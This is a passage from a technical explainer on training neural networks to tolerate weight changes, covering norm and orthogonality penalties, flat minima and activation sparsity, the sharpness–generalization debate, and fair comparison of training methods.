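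It's also unclear how much the particular norm penalty matters. In an experiment with 1,000 MNIST training images, Tsai and colleagues compared it with weight decay, which penalizes squared weights. The best accuracies at a limit of 0.002 were 61.3% with their penalty and 58.1% with weight decay. But three runs with otherwise identical settings and $\mu=0$, where neither penalty has any effect, scored 55.1%, 52.9% and 43.5%, so the 3-point gap between the penalties could easily be chance.

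The method's results on small networks are encouraging. Rounding the MNIST network's weights to 2 bits lowered its accuracy by 29 points, compared with 85 after ordinary training. Because the new loss doesn't involve rounding, this is better evidence of general tolerance than another test with the same kind of search. Training was slower, with each epoch (one pass through the training data) taking 6.7 seconds instead of 5.1.

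### Reducing the overlap between rows

To penalize overlap in their 2022 experiments, Muthukumar and Sulam divided each row of a layer's weight matrix by its length to get $\tilde W_k$, then minimized

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\frac{\eta}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\big\|I-\tilde W_k\tilde W_k^\top\big\|_F^2.$$

Here $K$ is the number of hidden layers and $\eta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the rows in each layer are at right angles to each other. Changing a row's length doesn't affect the penalty, so a network can't lower it by shrinking its weights.

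In the example network, the penalty term is 0 for the second layer and 4 for the first, the smallest value possible for four rows in two dimensions. All of it comes from pairs of opposite rows, such as those of units 1 and 4. Because the penalty squares the overlaps, opposite rows add as much to it as identical rows would, even though units with opposite rows are never active together in this network. The penalty also doesn't depend on the angles between rows and inputs, which determine how far an inactive unit is from switching on.

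Muthukumar and Sulam trained networks with two hidden layers of 500 units on MNIST and SVHN, with $\eta$ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. They tested the networks on 5,000 held-out MNIST images and 12,000 held-out SVHN images. Training with the penalty increased both the share of images they could certify would keep the correct label under input changes of a given size and the share that kept it under an actual attack of that size.

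RecurJac, an existing method for bounding a network's sensitivity to its input, certified the most images for networks trained without the penalty. For networks trained with the penalty, its results dropped sharply, while the sparsity-based method gave the best results on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN. RecurJac's guarantees got worse even though the networks had become harder to attack, so a change in a guaranteed radius can come from the looseness of the proof as well as from the network.

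These results concern input changes. Muthukumar and Sulam measured sensitivity to weight changes in networks with one hidden layer and no penalty, so the experiments don't show whether less overlap enlarges the tolerable radius for weights. They also derive a "robust flat radius", within which weight changes and input changes together can't alter any prediction on the training set, and suggest using it as a regularizer. That would target weight tolerance more directly, but the radius is a minimum over the training set, so it depends on the single most fragile image. A practical version would probably have to average over images.

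### Whether flat minima produce inactive units

SAM and weight noise both favour flat minima. If flat minima also have more inactive units, training for flatness could increase tolerance both directly and through those inactive units. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* that flatness causes activation sparsity, even in ordinary training. Earlier experiments had found that only a small share of units are active in many trained networks, although the loss contains no penalty on activity. Previous explanations covered only special cases, such as two-layer networks or the last layer at the first training step.

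The argument starts from the idea that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent steers training towards flat minima. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $K$ and then applies ReLU, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the values before the ReLU. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_K L=g\,x^\top,\qquad \|\nabla_K L\|_F^2=\|g\|^2\,\|x\|^2.$$

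If a model fits its data well, the average of this squared norm is close to the total curvature of the loss in those weights. A flat minimum therefore needs a small $g$ or a small $x$. Layer normalization, which rescales the vector entering the layer, stops $x$ from shrinking freely, so $g$ has to be small.

Inactive units help with this because ReLU's derivative is zero for them, so their entries in $g$ are zero. Peng and colleagues call this *gradient sparsity*, which for ReLU coincides with activation sparsity. In the example network, the gradient of the margin has entries 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the four units, so its squared norm is 2. It would be 4 if all four units were active.

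Peng and colleagues doubt that smaller weight matrices explain small gradients, citing earlier evidence that weights tend to grow during training. They also doubt that $g$ lies mostly in directions that $K$ barely transmits back to earlier layers, because they found that in the image transformer ViT and the language model T5, most of the relevant matrix's nonzero eigenvalues stayed within a factor of 100 of each other for most of training. They conclude that the gradients are either sparse or have disappeared altogether.

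If the entries of $g$ are similar in size, switching off 90% of the units cuts its squared norm by a factor of 10. Lining up $g$ with the weakest directions could cut the transmitted part by as much as a factor of 100. The argument makes sparsity a plausible way for training to reach a flat minimum, but it doesn't show that training has to use it.

The formal results are also narrower than the general claim. For standard training, they cover fully connected networks with layer normalization. The theorem for transformers assumes dropout or other noise during training. Peng and colleagues prove the eigenvalue pattern only for the start of training. They use random matrix theory to argue that it persists, under assumptions about the gradients that they check empirically.

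In their largest experiments, they trained ViT-Base/16 on ImageNet-1K, a large image dataset, and T5-Base on C4, a collection of web text. They used a modified layer and a variant of squared ReLU, both based on the theory. Without these modifications, about 10% or 20% of the activations are nonzero. They report that the modifications reduced this share by about 50% during training and at least 36% in testing, in relative terms. Starting from 20%, that would leave about 10% of activations nonzero in training and at most about 13% in testing. Because the modifications changed the activation function, the experiment doesn't isolate flatness as the cause. Earlier work that they cite provides better evidence for a causal link, since it found that training with SAM produced sparser activations than ordinary training.

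Even if flatness produces more inactive units, it doesn't push them further below zero, because the curvature at the trained weights doesn't depend on how far below zero the units are. Training with noise of a realistic size might push them further, because it penalizes units that switch on under the noise.

### Whether flat minima generalize better

The argument about sparsity depends on training favouring flat minima, but not on the disputed claim that networks at flat minima predict better on new data. Dinh and colleagues used rescaling examples to show that the simplest measures of sharpness can't resolve this dispute, and later work turned to adaptive measures.

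*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* tested adaptive sharpness in 2023 on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned image and language models. Overall, adaptive sharpness didn't correlate well with error on new data. It was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, which improved generalization in some cases and worsened it in others. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

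SAM often improves accuracy, but flatness may not be the reason. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some settings, some of the flattest solutions generalized badly, yet algorithms that minimize sharpness still found solutions that generalized well.

*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) defends the link between sharpness and generalization using a different measure of sharpness. Attention depends on the product of two matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse doesn't change the output. This gives attention layers many more symmetries than simple rescaling. The paper's measure ignores such changes, and it correlates strongly with generalization in transformers for image and text classification. The weak correlations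 found in 2023 may therefore partly reflect the measure used, although a correlation doesn't establish that flatness causes better generalization.

This dispute matters much less for tolerance to weight changes, because a network that keeps its predictions after its weights are rounded is useful even if it is no more accurate on new data. The risk is treating a test-accuracy gain from SAM as evidence of a larger radius, or a larger radius as evidence of better generalization.

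### Comparing training methods

A fair comparison uses the same inputs for every network and measures weight changes relative to each layer's norm. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the network with $\lambda=0.0005$ kept 91% of its ordinary accuracy at a limit of 0.001, while the standard network kept 22%. Comparing these percentages is biased toward the more tolerant network if it classifies only the easier images correctly. To separate tolerance from accuracy, we can compare the two networks' radii on images that both classify correctly and also report ordinary accuracy on the full test set.

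The comparison should also account for compute. SAM needs two gradients per update, so the natural baseline is ordinary training with twice as many updates. Every method should have the same number of tuning trials for settings such as $\lambda$, $\rho$ or the learning rate. Each should also be trained several times, since the MNIST runs with $\mu=0$ differed by up to 12 points.

The tests should include kinds of weight change that the training didn't use. For a network trained with Gaussian noise, these could be rounding, deleted weights and worst-case changes found by search. For a network trained with 4-bit rounding, they could include rounding to a different grid. It's best to choose the settings before running these tests, because using the results to choose them would make the tests part of the training.

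In 2026, Sulyok and colleagues compared two ways of adding connections during training, at random or with a predictive rule, and found that which one made networks more tolerant of weight deletion depended on how the weights were deleted. Final accuracy was about the same on three of the four datasets, and the predictive rule did slightly better on the other. When they deleted the smallest weights first, the networks with randomly added connections held up better on all four datasets. When they deleted weights at random, the networks trained with the predictive rule did slightly better on three datasets, and there was almost no difference on the fourth.

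Sulyok and colleagues suggest that the reason is the distribution of the weights. Random rewiring left more weights of medium size, roughly 0.2 to 1. Deleting the smallest weights first leaves more of these in place, but random deletion removes some of them from the start. A third test shuffled weights of similar size within each layer, which changes what the layer computes but not its norm. In that test, each method did better on two datasets. Training time doesn't clearly favor either method, since random rewiring took about half as long per update but needed more epochs to reach the same accuracy.
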